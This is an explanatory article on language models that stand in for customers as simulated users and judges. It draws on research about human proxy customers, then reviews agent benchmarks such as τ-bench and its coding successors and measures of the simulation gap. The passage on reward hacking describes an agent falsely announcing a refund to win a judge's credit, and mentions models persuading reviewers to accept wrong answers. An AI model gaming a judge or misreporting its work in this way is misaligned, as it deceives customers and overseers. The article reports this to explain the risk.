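# Simulated users and model judges as stand-ins for unavailable customers

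## What customers do in iterative work, and how human proxies fail

Simulated users and model judges are language models that stand in for a customer while developers test, train or run an AI agent. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a database or a code editor. A simulated user plays the customer in a conversation with the agent. A model judge grades the agent's work with a score or a verdict. Developers use them mainly because real customers are expensive and busy, and because training an agent may take many thousands of conversations, far more than any group of customers would sit through.

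Software teams have used human stand-ins for customers for more than twenty years. Researchers have interviewed the people involved and measured some of the resulting problems. Their findings give a fair idea of which parts of a customer's job someone else can do and which parts tend to go wrong.

### The customer's four jobs

Iterative development means building a product in short cycles and changing the plan between them. Agile methods, a family of iterative approaches that took shape in the 1990s, are based on the assumption that nobody can write down every requirement in advance. A team builds a small piece, shows it to the customer and adjusts the plan. Throughout the project, someone on the customer's side therefore has to say what the product should do, answer questions as they come up, correct work in progress, and accept or reject the result.

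A document can cover much of the first of these jobs. Answering questions requires someone who is easy to reach and knows the business well enough to say, for example, what should happen to a half-finished order when a clerk logs out. Correcting work in progress requires looking at it often. Accepting the work requires the authority to refuse it, because a verdict means little otherwise.

Extreme Programming, an early agile method, gave all four jobs to an on-site customer, a client representative who works full time in the same room as the programmers. The on-site customer writes user stories (brief, non-technical descriptions of what the software should do) and is responsible for the tests that decide acceptance. A later edition of the method's founding book required only close contact and regular planning rather than constant presence. Scrum, another agile method, has a product owner instead.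 The product owner keeps the backlog, an ordered list of user stories, and decides what the team should build in the next sprint, a cycle of two to four weeks that ends with a demonstration.

A product owner has the authority to decide, whether or not they are the customer. A proxy product owner speaks and decides for the customer but is not the customer and lacks full authority. The Scrum.org post *What is a "Proxy" Product Owner?* (2017) describes the typical proxy as someone who gathers needs, orders the backlog and plans with the team, but does not control the budget, set the product's direction or have the final say over the backlog.

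### Why the real customer is often missing

The on-site customer's job is exhausting. Angela Martin studied it in her doctoral thesis, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*. Besides supplying requirements and controlling quality, customers had to deal with funders, clients and end users, and keep the trust of both the programmers and the wider business. The teams thought having an on-site customer was a drastic improvement on working from documents, but the customers were under constant pressure and worked long hours. Martin judged the arrangement unsustainable and a great risk to projects. *The XP Customer Team*, by Martin and Biddle, quotes a customer from the same research who was losing about half the working day to technical integration with other systems and thought the project needed "about three of me".

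In a smaller study, *On-site customer in an XP project*, Koskela and Abrahamsson (2004) followed a single project whose customer was with the team almost all the time, and found that helping the developers took only 21% of his work effort. This is still compatible with Martin's results, because his customers were burdened heavily by dealing with everyone else in the organisation. Answering programmers' questions may take a fifth of a customer's week, while those other dealings take up the rest and more.

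In large companies, the person with the authority is usually a senior executive. Bass (2014), in *How Product Owner Teams Scale Agile Methods to Large Distributed Enterprises*, found that such sponsors did not have time to work out needs in detail or explain them to large numbers of developers. O'Reilly's *The Art of Lean Software Development* points out that the customer may also be unable to afford a full-time representative, or may consist of many individual users, with no single person to invite.

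Hoda, Noble and Marshall (2011), in *The impact of inadequate customer collaboration on self-organizing Agile teams*, interviewed 30 practitioners from 16 organisations in New Zealand and India over three years and found that lack of customer involvement was one of the biggest challenges the teams faced. Many teams had developed workarounds, which the researchers call "Agile Undercover", to keep up agile practice when the customer was absent or ineffective. Ten years later Ciancarini, Ergasheva and colleagues, in *Empirical Research on Customer Communication Challenges in the Companies Adopting Agile Practices*, interviewed 30 people, mostly product owners and product managers, at 20 companies in Russia and found that communication with customers was still a key difficulty. Neither study measures how often customers are absent across the industry. Both also rely on people who work on the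 supplier's side, or close to it, and who have some reason to find fault with customers.

### What absence costs

The most detailed figures come from four Finnish projects, each with five or six developers. They appear in a 2006 study by Korkala, Abrahamsson and Kyllönen, reprinted in Korkala's 2015 thesis, *Customer communication in distributed agile software development*. All four teams used the same agile method and worked in five iterations over eight weeks, but they differed in how much they met the customer face to face. The researchers measured the share of each team's tasks that were defect fixes.

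| Project | Where the customer was | Contact during an iteration | Defect-fixing share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | On site 80% of the time | Face to face | 6.3% |
| Case 2 | In the same building (three customers) | Email, and face to face on demand | 9.4% |
| Case 3 | In the same city; on site at the start and end of each iteration | Email | 24.7% |
| Case 4 | In another city after the first two weeks | Email and telephone | 41.8% |

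Only the Case 4 team logged how long each repair took. Defects that came from the developers or the platform took 740 minutes to repair. Defects that closer contact with the customer could have prevented took 1,210 minutes, about 62% of the total, and the team spent most of that time on features that did not work as the customer had expected. By the last release, the team had cancelled all remaining features and was only doing repairs.

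The customers had not felt neglected. The developers had encouraged them to use richer channels, and they preferred short emailed reports that listed each user story as started or done. "Emails will do just fine, they are enough," said the customer in Case 3. But a customer who reads only that a search feature is done has nothing to correct. In Cases 2 and 3 the customers never gave feedback on the reports, and in Case 4 the customer replied once. The four projects had different products and customers, so comparing them cannot establish what caused the defects. The repair log from Case 4 is better evidence because it ties particular defects to particular misunderstandings. All of these customers were real, so the figures measure the harm done by distance between customers and developers and are not direct evidence about proxies.

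Project overruns show a similar pattern. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund, in *The Relationship between Customer Collaboration and Software Project Overruns*, interviewed the managers of 18 projects at one Norwegian consultancy. They measured overrun as the gap between actual and estimated effort, divided by the smaller of the two. The 11 projects with daily customer contact overran by an average of 9%, and the seven without it by 58%. The medians are closer, at 19% and 35%, so a few large overruns account for much of the difference in means. People may also simply talk more on projects that are going well.

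The same paper cites a questionnaire in which 307 Norwegian software professionals rated a competent customer able to make decisions as the most important protection against overruns. The evidence calls for some caution. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund review earlier research which found that managers on the developers' side readily blame customers for failure and credit themselves with success, and most of the interview evidence on customers comes from such managers.

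### Who steps in

Bass's study looks most closely at the people who stand in for unavailable customers. Between 2010 and 2012 he interviewed 46 practitioners at eight international companies in London, Bangalore and Delhi, most of whom worked on large projects with the client in one country and the developers in another. He used grounded theory, labeling passages in the transcripts and comparing the labels until stable categories appeared. He identified nine functions that people carried out in the product owner role.

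Three of these are part of the role in any Scrum textbook. The groom gathers requirements, the prioritiser orders them by their value to the business, and the release master approves the release plans. The other six arise when projects are large or spread across sites. The technical architect keeps the design consistent across teams, the governor checks that the project follows company policy, and the risk assessor watches for technical complexity. The communicator links the sites by video and telephone. The traveller spends time at the client's offices, learns the client's needs first-hand and answers the developers' queries from there. The intermediary stands between the developers and the senior executives who are paying for the work.

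The intermediary is closest to a proxy product owner in the strict sense. Bass reports that this person belongs to the development team, and one delivery manager attributed the arrangement to the real product owner's limited availability. Over time, a team may stop distinguishing proxies from customers. At one internet company, product managers in California collected requests from several continents, and an engineering manager in Bangalore said of them that "for us, they are the customers".

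Martin and Biddle found something similar when they interviewed 66 people on 11 Extreme Programming projects. Every project had a customer team, not the single on-site customer that many readers of the method had imagined. The team's central member, called the Negotiator in the study, got the interested parties to agree on what to build, usually without having full responsibility for the decision. The team also included Diplomats, each a real member of the group they represented. Because the customer on these projects was already a group, a proxy replaces a process of negotiation as well as a person.

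### Five ways in which proxies fail

These studies and practitioners' advice point to five recurring failures of human proxies: they lack knowledge of the customer's needs, lack authority, cause delays, pursue their own agenda, or are captured by the team they supervise. The evidence for these failures is uneven.

Missing knowledge is the proxy failure that a team is least likely to notice, because a proxy who doesn't know the answer may well give one anyway. When the customer is absent, everyone can see that the question is still open. Two user researchers, writing in Communications of the ACM, explain why a company's own support and sales staff make poor substitutes for users. These staff know the software and its workarounds thoroughly, have internal tools that outsiders lack, and don't work under the user's time pressure, so they can get through a screen that would defeat a paying customer.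 They also give a lopsided account of what users need, since they hear most from the largest accounts and about faults in the existing product, and may overlook requirements that it has never served. The researchers argue from industry experience and give no measurements, but their explanation is plausible.

A single customer does not always have both knowledge and authority. The same article distinguishes the person who chooses a product from the person who uses it. In business software, a purchasing committee decides, and the people who will use the product every day may have no say. A proxy who accurately represents the buyer can therefore still misrepresent the user.

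When a proxy lacks the authority to make decisions, the harm appears late. Martin and Biddle describe a development manager who needed someone from the operations department on her steering group and picked a junior employee because he was available. He could not make the decisions that the project required of his department. His presence hid this gap, and the project went on as if operations had agreed, until the operations group vetoed the launch at the meeting that was to approve it. In a comment on the Scrum.org post, a reader recalls working with five proxies at once, none of whom could decide anything or reach the people who could.

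When customer representatives lack authority, projects are delayed because decisions must be referred to someone else. One of Bass's interviewees, a project manager with over 30 years in the industry, described a major British bank whose representatives had ill-defined roles and where nobody made real decisions about the project. One governance meeting took place every two weeks and a higher-level one every four to six weeks. A team working in two-week sprints can lose a whole sprint waiting for the next meeting to answer a question. The bank's progress reports also no longer reflected the work. Its system showed nearly every project as green, while the manager would have marked them all red.

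Information can also get lost when it passes through a go-between. In a 2007 study in Korkala's thesis, two teams 600 kilometres apart were building parts of one product. They were not free to discuss technical matters directly, and everything went through the customer. The team building the mobile application never received the details of the protocol for communicating with the main system. The go-between was the actual customer, so this kind of loss comes from the extra link and can happen however well qualified the go-between is.

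A proxy may also have personal goals. Bass and Haxby's *Tailoring Product Ownership in Large-Scale Agile*, based on 93 interviews at 21 organisations, lists good and bad behaviour for each product-owner role. The bad behaviour for the intermediary is interfering and wanting to put one's own stamp on everything. An opinion piece on Java Code Geeks argues that good product owners are usually ambitious and see the project as a career step, so a team that pleases its product owner may be making enemies elsewhere in the company. This evidence is thin, and real customers have private agendas too. One of Martin and Biddle's user representatives spoke of having to put personal preferences aside. But a customer who follows a personal whim has to live with the resulting product.

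Capture means that the proxy comes to see the work as the team does and stops acting as a check on it. The conditions for it are common. Bass's intermediaries came from the development team, and the Scrum.org post says that proxies easily emerge from the IT department and are often former project managers. The book from O'Reilly says that customer proxies should not be members of the development team, because of the conflict of interest, and must be willing to stand up to the team and even to management. Shore and Warden (2021), in *Real Customer Involvement*, instead place their on-site customers inside the team, though they warn that these customers can become so absorbed in daily details that they lose track of what real customers want. Koskela and Abrahamsson noticed a related effect in the single project they studied, where an on-site customer could create a false sense of confidence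 in the system.

None of these sources measures how much bad work a captured proxy accepts. Capture of human proxies is a plausible danger that experienced people take seriously, but the research on it is much weaker than the research on distance and delay.

### When the proxy is the better customer

Using a proxy is sometimes better than holding out for the real customer, because the alternative is often the bank that never decides or the customer who never comments on a status report. Some commenters under the Scrum.org post defend the role. One says that a proxy can settle acceptance criteria and keep the team moving while the product owner is away, and another finds a proxy on the supplier's side useful when the client is a separate company.

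A proxy can also know more than the customer. Shore and Warden describe a team building software to analyse data from mass spectrometers, instruments that identify chemicals by weighing their molecules. Its domain expert was a chemist who had used the company's old program in a previous job and could say what worked and what did not. They credit her with making the product more valuable. A programmer in Martin and Biddle's study described a great customer who had huge domain knowledge and the determination to tell developers what to build. That customer was a business analyst rather than an end user.

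Even a real, cooperative customer does not guarantee a good product. In *Usability assessment of an extreme programming project*, Jokela and Abrahamsson examined a controlled project with close customer cooperation and found that extreme programming paid almost no attention to whether the software was easy to use. A customer can answer every question promptly and still lack the skill to judge usability. A project can succeed even when the customer lacks formal authority. On one large project that Martin and Biddle studied, the customer went ahead without written sign-offs, relying on a senior executive's sense of what people would tolerate, and the organisation regarded the project as a success.

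These studies suggest that good proxies know the field from having worked in it, are willing to make decisions, and have the backing of someone powerful. It is unknown how much better or worse they do than the customers they replace, because none of the studies gave the same task to a customer and a proxy and compared the results. That comparison would be expensive to arrange with people, but it costs much less with language models, since a researcher can run one set of tasks with real users and again with simulated ones.

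### Language models as proxies

A model proxy is a language model that developers use in the customer's place. Simulated users and model judges are both model proxies, and they divide the four jobs between them. The simulated user makes a request, answers the agent's questions and objects when the agent goes wrong. It works from written instructions about who the customer is and what they want, so its information about the customer's needs is limited to those instructions and whatever the model has learned about people in general.

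The model judge takes the customer's place in deciding whether work is acceptable. It may evaluate a finished piece of work, such as a program or a report, or the transcript of a whole conversation. The judge usually applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. For an agent that handles airline bookings, one criterion might be that the agent checked the passenger's identity before changing a flight. The developer decides how much weight to give the judge's verdict.

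Developers use model proxies in benchmarks, training and live development. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a language model plays the person who needs help. In training, the proxy's replies and scores shape the agent's behaviour. In live development, an agent may put its questions to a simulated customer when the real one is away, or a judge may decide whether a change to a program goes forward. The same error does different harm in each setting. On a benchmark, it can put agents in the wrong order. In training, it can become a habit that appears wherever the agent is used. In live development, it can result in a customer getting a bad product.

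Training deserves the most care. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward comes from a model judge, the agent learns to do whatever the judge scores highly, which usually overlaps with good work, but never perfectly.

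In reward hacking, an agent raises its measured score without doing the intended work better. For example, if a judge gives credit when a customer-service transcript ends with the problem apparently solved, an agent could earn that credit by announcing a refund it never issued. People can be fooled this way too, and training on human approval has produced models that were better at persuading reviewers to accept wrong answers. Reward hacking resembles the capture of a human proxy, but it doesn't require a friendship or shared deadline, because training tries many variations of the agent's behaviour and keeps those the judge accepts.

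## How a simulated user is built and run

Several recent simulated users are based on the design in *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025). The benchmark has a fictional online shop and airline, each with a database of customers and their orders or reservations. In each of the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something changed and the agent has to handle the request. An episode is one run through a task, from the first message to the last.

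### One episode of τ-bench

The simulated user starts with an instruction of a few sentences, hidden from the agent, describing who the customer is, what they want, and what they will settle for if they cannot have it. The agent starts with a policy document containing the company's rules, and with tools that read or change the database. The simulated user cannot see the database or the agent's tool calls, so the two have to exchange messages to get the information they lack.

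In an invented example, the instruction describes Dana Okafor, who lives in zip code 60614 and has bought a black desk lamp and a kettle. Dana wants to exchange the lamp for a white one. If white is out of stock, she will return the lamp for a refund to her credit card, and she wants to know the amount. She does not remember her order number, and she writes short messages.

The simulated user opens with "Hi, I'd like to swap a lamp I bought for a white one." The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, so the agent asks for an email address or a name and zip code. The simulated user gives Dana's name and zip code. The agent looks up her account, finds the order and checks the stock, which has no white lamps left. It reports this and offers a return, and the simulated user replies, "OK, return it then. How much do I get back?" The policy also requires explicit consent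 before any change to the database, so the agent says that $38.50 for the lamp will be refunded to the original credit card and asks the simulated user to confirm. After the simulated user confirms, the agent calls the return tool. The simulated user then sends a stop marker, a fixed string of characters that makes the surrounding program end the episode.

The program now compares the final database with a target that the benchmark's designers prepared. In Dana's case, the lamp should be marked for return with the refund going to her card, and everything else should be unchanged. The program also searches the agent's messages for the text "38.50". The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. It would score 0 if it had also returned the kettle. But it would still score 1 if it had not asked for consent, because the final database would be the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge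 this gap, saying that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode.

The simulated user's opinion does not affect the score. If the agent issued a wrong refund, it would fail even if Dana left happy. Nobody has to wait for a verdict, as teams do when a human proxy lacks authority, because the designers decided what counts as success when they set the target.

This only works if each instruction leads to a single correct result. If Dana's instruction didn't specify how she wanted her refund, the simulated user might choose the credit card in one episode and a gift card in the next. The designers drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and removed any ambiguity they found. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task with a low success rate. As a result, the simulated customer's wants are fully specified from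 the start, so it can reveal a need late but cannot discover one. Agile methods, by contrast, were made for customers who don't know exactly what they want at the start.

### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

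pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts all the groups of k trials that one could pick from the n, and the top counts the groups that contain only successes.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 6 out of 8 trials. Of the C(8,4) = 70 ways to pick four trials, C(6,4) = 15 contain no failure, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but with so few trials this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. For the same agent, pass@4 is 1, because only two trials failed and any four must include a success. Pass@k is a reasonable measure when a programmer can run tests and keep the attempt that works, but a customer whose flight was wrongly cancelled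 can't choose among attempts.

When Yao and colleagues tested gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it succeeded in about 61% of single retail trials, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been about 2%. The model must have succeeded at some tasks almost every time and at others only occasionally.

The simulated user also affects these numbers. Both models generate text with some randomness, so the customer phrases the request differently in each trial and sometimes makes mistakes. For *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had pairs of annotators mark the simulated user's errors in conversations. They found errors in 40% of 50 retail conversations and 47% of 100 airline conversations. Most were harmless, but in 12% of the retail conversations and 13% of the airline ones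 the error made the task impossible, for example because the simulated user asked for something that contradicted its instruction.

Errors at this rate can lower pass^k substantially. If the simulated user causes 12% of retail trials to fail at random, a perfect agent can pass only 88% of them, and its pass^4 will be about 0.60. If the errors occur on the same few tasks every time, a perfect agent's pass^4 stays near 0.88. Either way, some of the agent's measured unreliability may come from the simulated user.

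### A customer who can act

The customer in τ-bench can only talk, but someone with a broken phone also has to operate it. Barres and colleagues therefore added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone. Half of them read the phone's state and half change it. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records and cannot operate the phone. Formally, this is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several players act on a shared situation, each sees only part of it, and all receive the same reward.

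In one task, a phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent asks the simulated user to check the connection. The simulated user calls a tool to get the phone's status, then describes the result in a message. It switches airplane mode off at the agent's request and reports that there is still no signal. The signal returns only after the agent thinks to ask about the SIM card and the simulated user reinserts it. The program scores the episode by checking whether the phone is connected.

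The designers build such tasks by combining small faults, each with a known fix and a check that the fix worked. They use 114 of the 2,285 resulting combinations. Ordinary code determines how the phone behaves, so the simulated user has less to make up. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in the telecom domain to this. The simulated user made errors in 16% of conversations there, and serious errors in 6%.

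They also measured how much harder the customer makes the task. In a version without a customer, the agent received a written summary of the problem and operated the phone itself. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 did 18 percentage points worse, and its o4-mini 25 points worse, when they had to guide a customer. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures don't show what agents can do now.

### What makes a simulated customer hard to serve

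The designer of a simulated user decides how much help the agent gets, partly by choosing what the customer knows. Instructions in τ²-bench list known and unknown facts separately. One customer, for example, does not remember their email address. Under the general guidelines, the simulated user must treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown and never invent it. Without this rule, it could easily make up answers, as human proxies sometimes do.

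The τ²-bench guidelines tell the simulated user to give each piece of information only when the agent asks for it. If the user's first message contained the whole instruction, the episode would only test whether the agent can carry out a written order. If the agent requests several actions at once, the simulated user is supposed to insist on one at a time.

The persona is a short description of the customer's character and skills. The telecom domain has an easy persona, a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and a hard one, a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and fears that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. Surprisingly, agents did as badly or worse with a simulated user who had no persona as they did with the librarian. The designers assigned personas to tasks at random, so chance differences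 in task difficulty may explain some of this, but the results suggest that leaving the persona blank does not produce a neutral or average customer.

A simulated user's patience can vary too. Some telecom instructions call for mild frustration after the first failed repair. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) defines four kinds of uncooperative behavior that leave the customer's goal unchanged. Leading agents of the time did significantly worse with these customers.

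A customer's reactions also depend on whether they can see the work. In τ-bench, the simulated user learns what has happened only from the agent's messages. If the agent announces a refund that it never issued, Dana thanks it and ends the conversation. The Finnish customers who relied on emailed status reports were in a similar position. The telecom customer can at least check the phone's status bar.

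Finally, the simulation needs a rule for stopping. In τ²-bench, the simulated user has three stop markers: one for a satisfied customer, one for a transfer to another agent, and one for a conversation that has gone beyond what the instruction covers. Stopping too early denies the agent a chance to recover from a mistake, and stopping too late gives it extra attempts.

### Replaying real coding sessions

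People who work with coding agents look at the code as it changes, add requests and object to parts of the result. Public recordings of such sessions give designers a better basis for a simulated user than imagination. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,260 recorded sessions and turned 109 of them, just under 1%, into tasks. Filters removed sessions with too little conversation or code editing, and sessions in which the person had written most of the final change. A language model then screened out work that depended on something outside the project, such as a live service or private passwords, and an agent rebuilt each remaining project in an isolated environment. This selection favors clear goals and mature public projects, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark includes little ambiguous or open-ended work.

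Simply replaying a user's messages to a new agent would not work, because the third message might complain about a bug that the new agent never introduced. The simulated user therefore works from fixed anchors, notes drawn once from the recording about who the user was, what they wanted and what prompted them to speak up. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user also receives a summary of what the agent has just done, including its changes to the code, and a record of its own earlier decisions. It then picks one of five actions:

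- stay silent and let the agent continue
- ask a question
- redirect the agent
- add a new requirement
- ask the agent to inspect something external, such as a linked document

The simulated user stays silent by default, because commenting after every turn would give the agent help that the original user never offered. Staying silent does not use up any of the original user's messages, so the simulated user can still raise a point later.

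A model judge scores the finished code against a rubric. Wu, Zhao and colleagues also count how often the simulated user had to correct the agent, with one point for an explicit correction and 0.2 for a hint. Of the seven agents they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded most often, in 63% of runs, and needed the least correction, at 1.38 points per run. MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% of runs and needed 2.17 points. Across the seven agents, the correlation between success and correction was −0.92. Part of this correlation follows from the design, because the simulated user is meant to correct the agent when the work goes wrong.

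The simulated users conveyed between 71% and 74% of what the recorded users had asked for, depending on the agent. In a separate test, four annotators saw pairs of sessions and tried to identify the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is not statistically different from guessing. Wu, Zhao and colleagues take this result as a sign of realism, but a simulated user can seem natural and still give the agent more or less help than a real person would.

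### Hiding a finished specification

Another way to create a conversation is to take a fully specified task and hide most of the specification from the agent. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues did this in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) with 75 tasks, 25 from each of three existing coding benchmarks. The simulated user knows the full specification but opens with a brief, vague request, then adds requirements a few at a time and criticizes the work as it goes. It can also inspect the agent's files with read-and-search commands. The original benchmark's tests and criteria determine whether the final code is correct, and the simulated user never sees them.

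The persona comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. Its most common type of user is the "Expert Nitpicker", typically a senior developer who writes short, direct messages and cares about exact details. For comparison, Raghavendra and colleagues ran a neutral version with no special persona, which simply explained the requirements when the agent asked. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved.

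| Agent | Full specification at once | Neutral simulated user | Expert Nitpicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the two strongest agents, most of the drop in scores had already happened with the neutral customer. The nitpicking persona made conversations about twice as long for most agents but lowered their scores by only a few more points. Most of the drop seems to come from having to get the requirements through conversation at all.

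The language model behind the simulated user also made a difference. In the table, the nitpicker simulated users ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT 5.5 solved slightly more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran the simulated users on GPT 5.5 instead, Claude Opus 4.8 solved more, 30.7% of tasks against 24.0%. The GPT 5.5 version inspected the files four to five times as often for most agents and spread its requirements over more messages. With 75 tasks, gaps of this size could be chance, but a single simulated user is not enough to pick a winner.

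Some failures were not the agent's fault. The researchers had a language model label the causes of 287 failed attempts, and about 12% of the labels were for a requirement that the simulated user had never mentioned. A human proxy might leave out a requirement because they don't know about it, but the simulated user had the information and did not pass it on. In some cases the agent may not have given it the chance, since Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the simulated user could reveal the rest.

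A second model can check the simulated user's messages before the agent receives them. In *SWE-DIVE*, by Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026), a validator model rejects messages that stray from the task, don't fit the assigned role or are hard to act on, and the simulated user has to try again. There are three roles: the Expert Nitpicker, a Vague Requester who leaves most decisions to the agent, and a Mind Changer who changes its mind partway through. The session ends when the simulated user returns "done" or the program reaches a turn limit.

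Brehme and colleagues have so far run only a pilot on 11 tasks, which is too small to rank the roles. In one conversation, the Vague Requester asked for a bug fix and then asked, in general terms, whether the fix covered every case. The agent responded by rewriting much of the file, and ten tests that had passed before now failed. The simulated user, which could see the code changes but had no test results, replied, "Looks fine to me." The work failed the project's tests, which decide the outcome in SWE-DIVE, but in live development without such tests, that reply might have counted as acceptance.

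Converted tasks limit how far the Mind Changer can change its request, because the tests still expect the original result. The role is supposed to change what the agent should build, but in the published example the simulated user only changed its mind about how to fix the same bug.

### Customers who change how they talk

Real users also vary in how well they explain a problem, even within one session. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates this variation from 20,859 sessions with a company's internal coding assistant. It classifies each message by whether the user describes the symptom clearly or vaguely, and by what theory of the cause they offer. They may offer no theory, a correct one, a mistaken one that they drop when the agent explains why it is wrong, or a mistaken one that they defend until they see evidence. Together, these distinctions give eight styles. Of the sessions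 that changed code, 53% opened with a clear symptom and no theory, 23% with a vague symptom and no theory, and 19% with a clear symptom and the correct cause.

For each task, the researchers drew a sequence of styles in advance, using the observed probability of moving from one style to another, so every agent faces the same changes of style on the same task. They also fixed the facts that the simulated user may reveal. The simulated user answers any direct question first. If there is none, it brings up the most serious visible failure, then any important case the agent has missed, then minor ones. One model writes each message along with a verdict on the agent's progress, and a second model from another company reviews both before they take effect. The second model rewrote 40.9% of them, so the simulated customer would have behaved quite differently without this review.

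UserSWE has 72 bug-fixing tasks, and the tests run after every turn. Agents have up to five turns for tasks with one bug report and eight for tasks with two. The main score is higher when an agent finishes in fewer turns. Success on turn k of K earns (K + 1 − k)/K, so an agent that succeeds on the third of five turns scores 0.6, and one that fails scores 0. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn, so asking a question lowers the score less than a failed attempt does. The table gives results for five of the eleven agents.

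| Agent | Solved in 1 turn | Within 3 turns | Within 8 turns | Speed-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 58.3% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn, despite refusing some of them, and GPT-6-Astra solved the most by the end. The top four finished within six points of each other, so their exact order means little. The improvement over the turns is much larger than those gaps, but the simulated user is unusually well informed because it uses the hidden tests to help choose what to bring up. A real customer notices only the failures they happen to run into.

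Wu, Luo and colleagues also gave four agents a simulated customer who was clear and right about the cause in every message. Among real sessions that lasted at least five turns, only 2.8% had a user who stayed that way for five turns in a row. Three of the agents did better with the simulated customer, and Kimi-K3 did slightly worse. GPT-6-Astra gained the most, rising from 0.580 to 0.656 on the 50 tasks with a single bug report.

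## How simulated users differ from real people

The simulation gap is the difference between an agent's benchmark score with simulated users and its score with real people on the same tasks. To measure it, researchers have to replace the simulated user with real people and keep everything else the same. Two research groups have done this with τ-bench, which is well suited to it because its instructions, database and scoring program work the same way whether the user is simulated or real.

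### People in the customer's seat

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants read the kind of instruction a simulated user gets, played the customer it described in a chat with an agent, and then completed a survey about the conversation. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another. Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks with the same agent. Four of these models had been trained specifically to imitate users or behave like people.

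A language model also checked the participants' work, and the researchers kept only the conversations it passed. In a comparison of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that the researchers judged good. The filter may have removed some ordinary human sloppiness. If so, real customers differ from simulated ones more than the published figures indicate.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The Americans came from three age groups and were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants from the other countries were all between 18 and 34. Most groups had about 40 people.

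### How they talk

Zhou and colleagues used word lists and text patterns to compare the customers' messages on communication style, amount of information, how customers ask for or give clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. The table shows some of the larger differences. UserLM-8B is one of the models with special training.

| Feature of the customer's messages | People | Simulated users |
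|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Changes approach or suggests an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

People often type fragments. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and zip code. A human participant typed only the name and five digits. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the participant needed eight.

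Simulated users also tend to give more details at once than real people do, although this varies by model. An agent that receives a name, an email address and an order number in the first message doesn't have to work out what to ask. On clarification, some models hedge more than people and others hedge less. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, even when its instruction was perfectly clear. UserLM-8B rarely hedged and used expressions of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

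How simulated users react to mistakes matters most when they stand in for a customer whose job includes correcting the work. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human participant told it so, and later typed "Wrong reservation" twice more. In the same task with GPT-4o as the customer, the agent questioned the booking number. GPT-4o apologized for being unsure, then told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. The evidence on reactions to mistakes is weaker than the rest, because the researchers counted changes of approach across all messages, not just those that followed an error. Many τ-bench instructions also give the customer a second choice to fall back on, so simulated users may have made some of these changes only because they were following the instruction.

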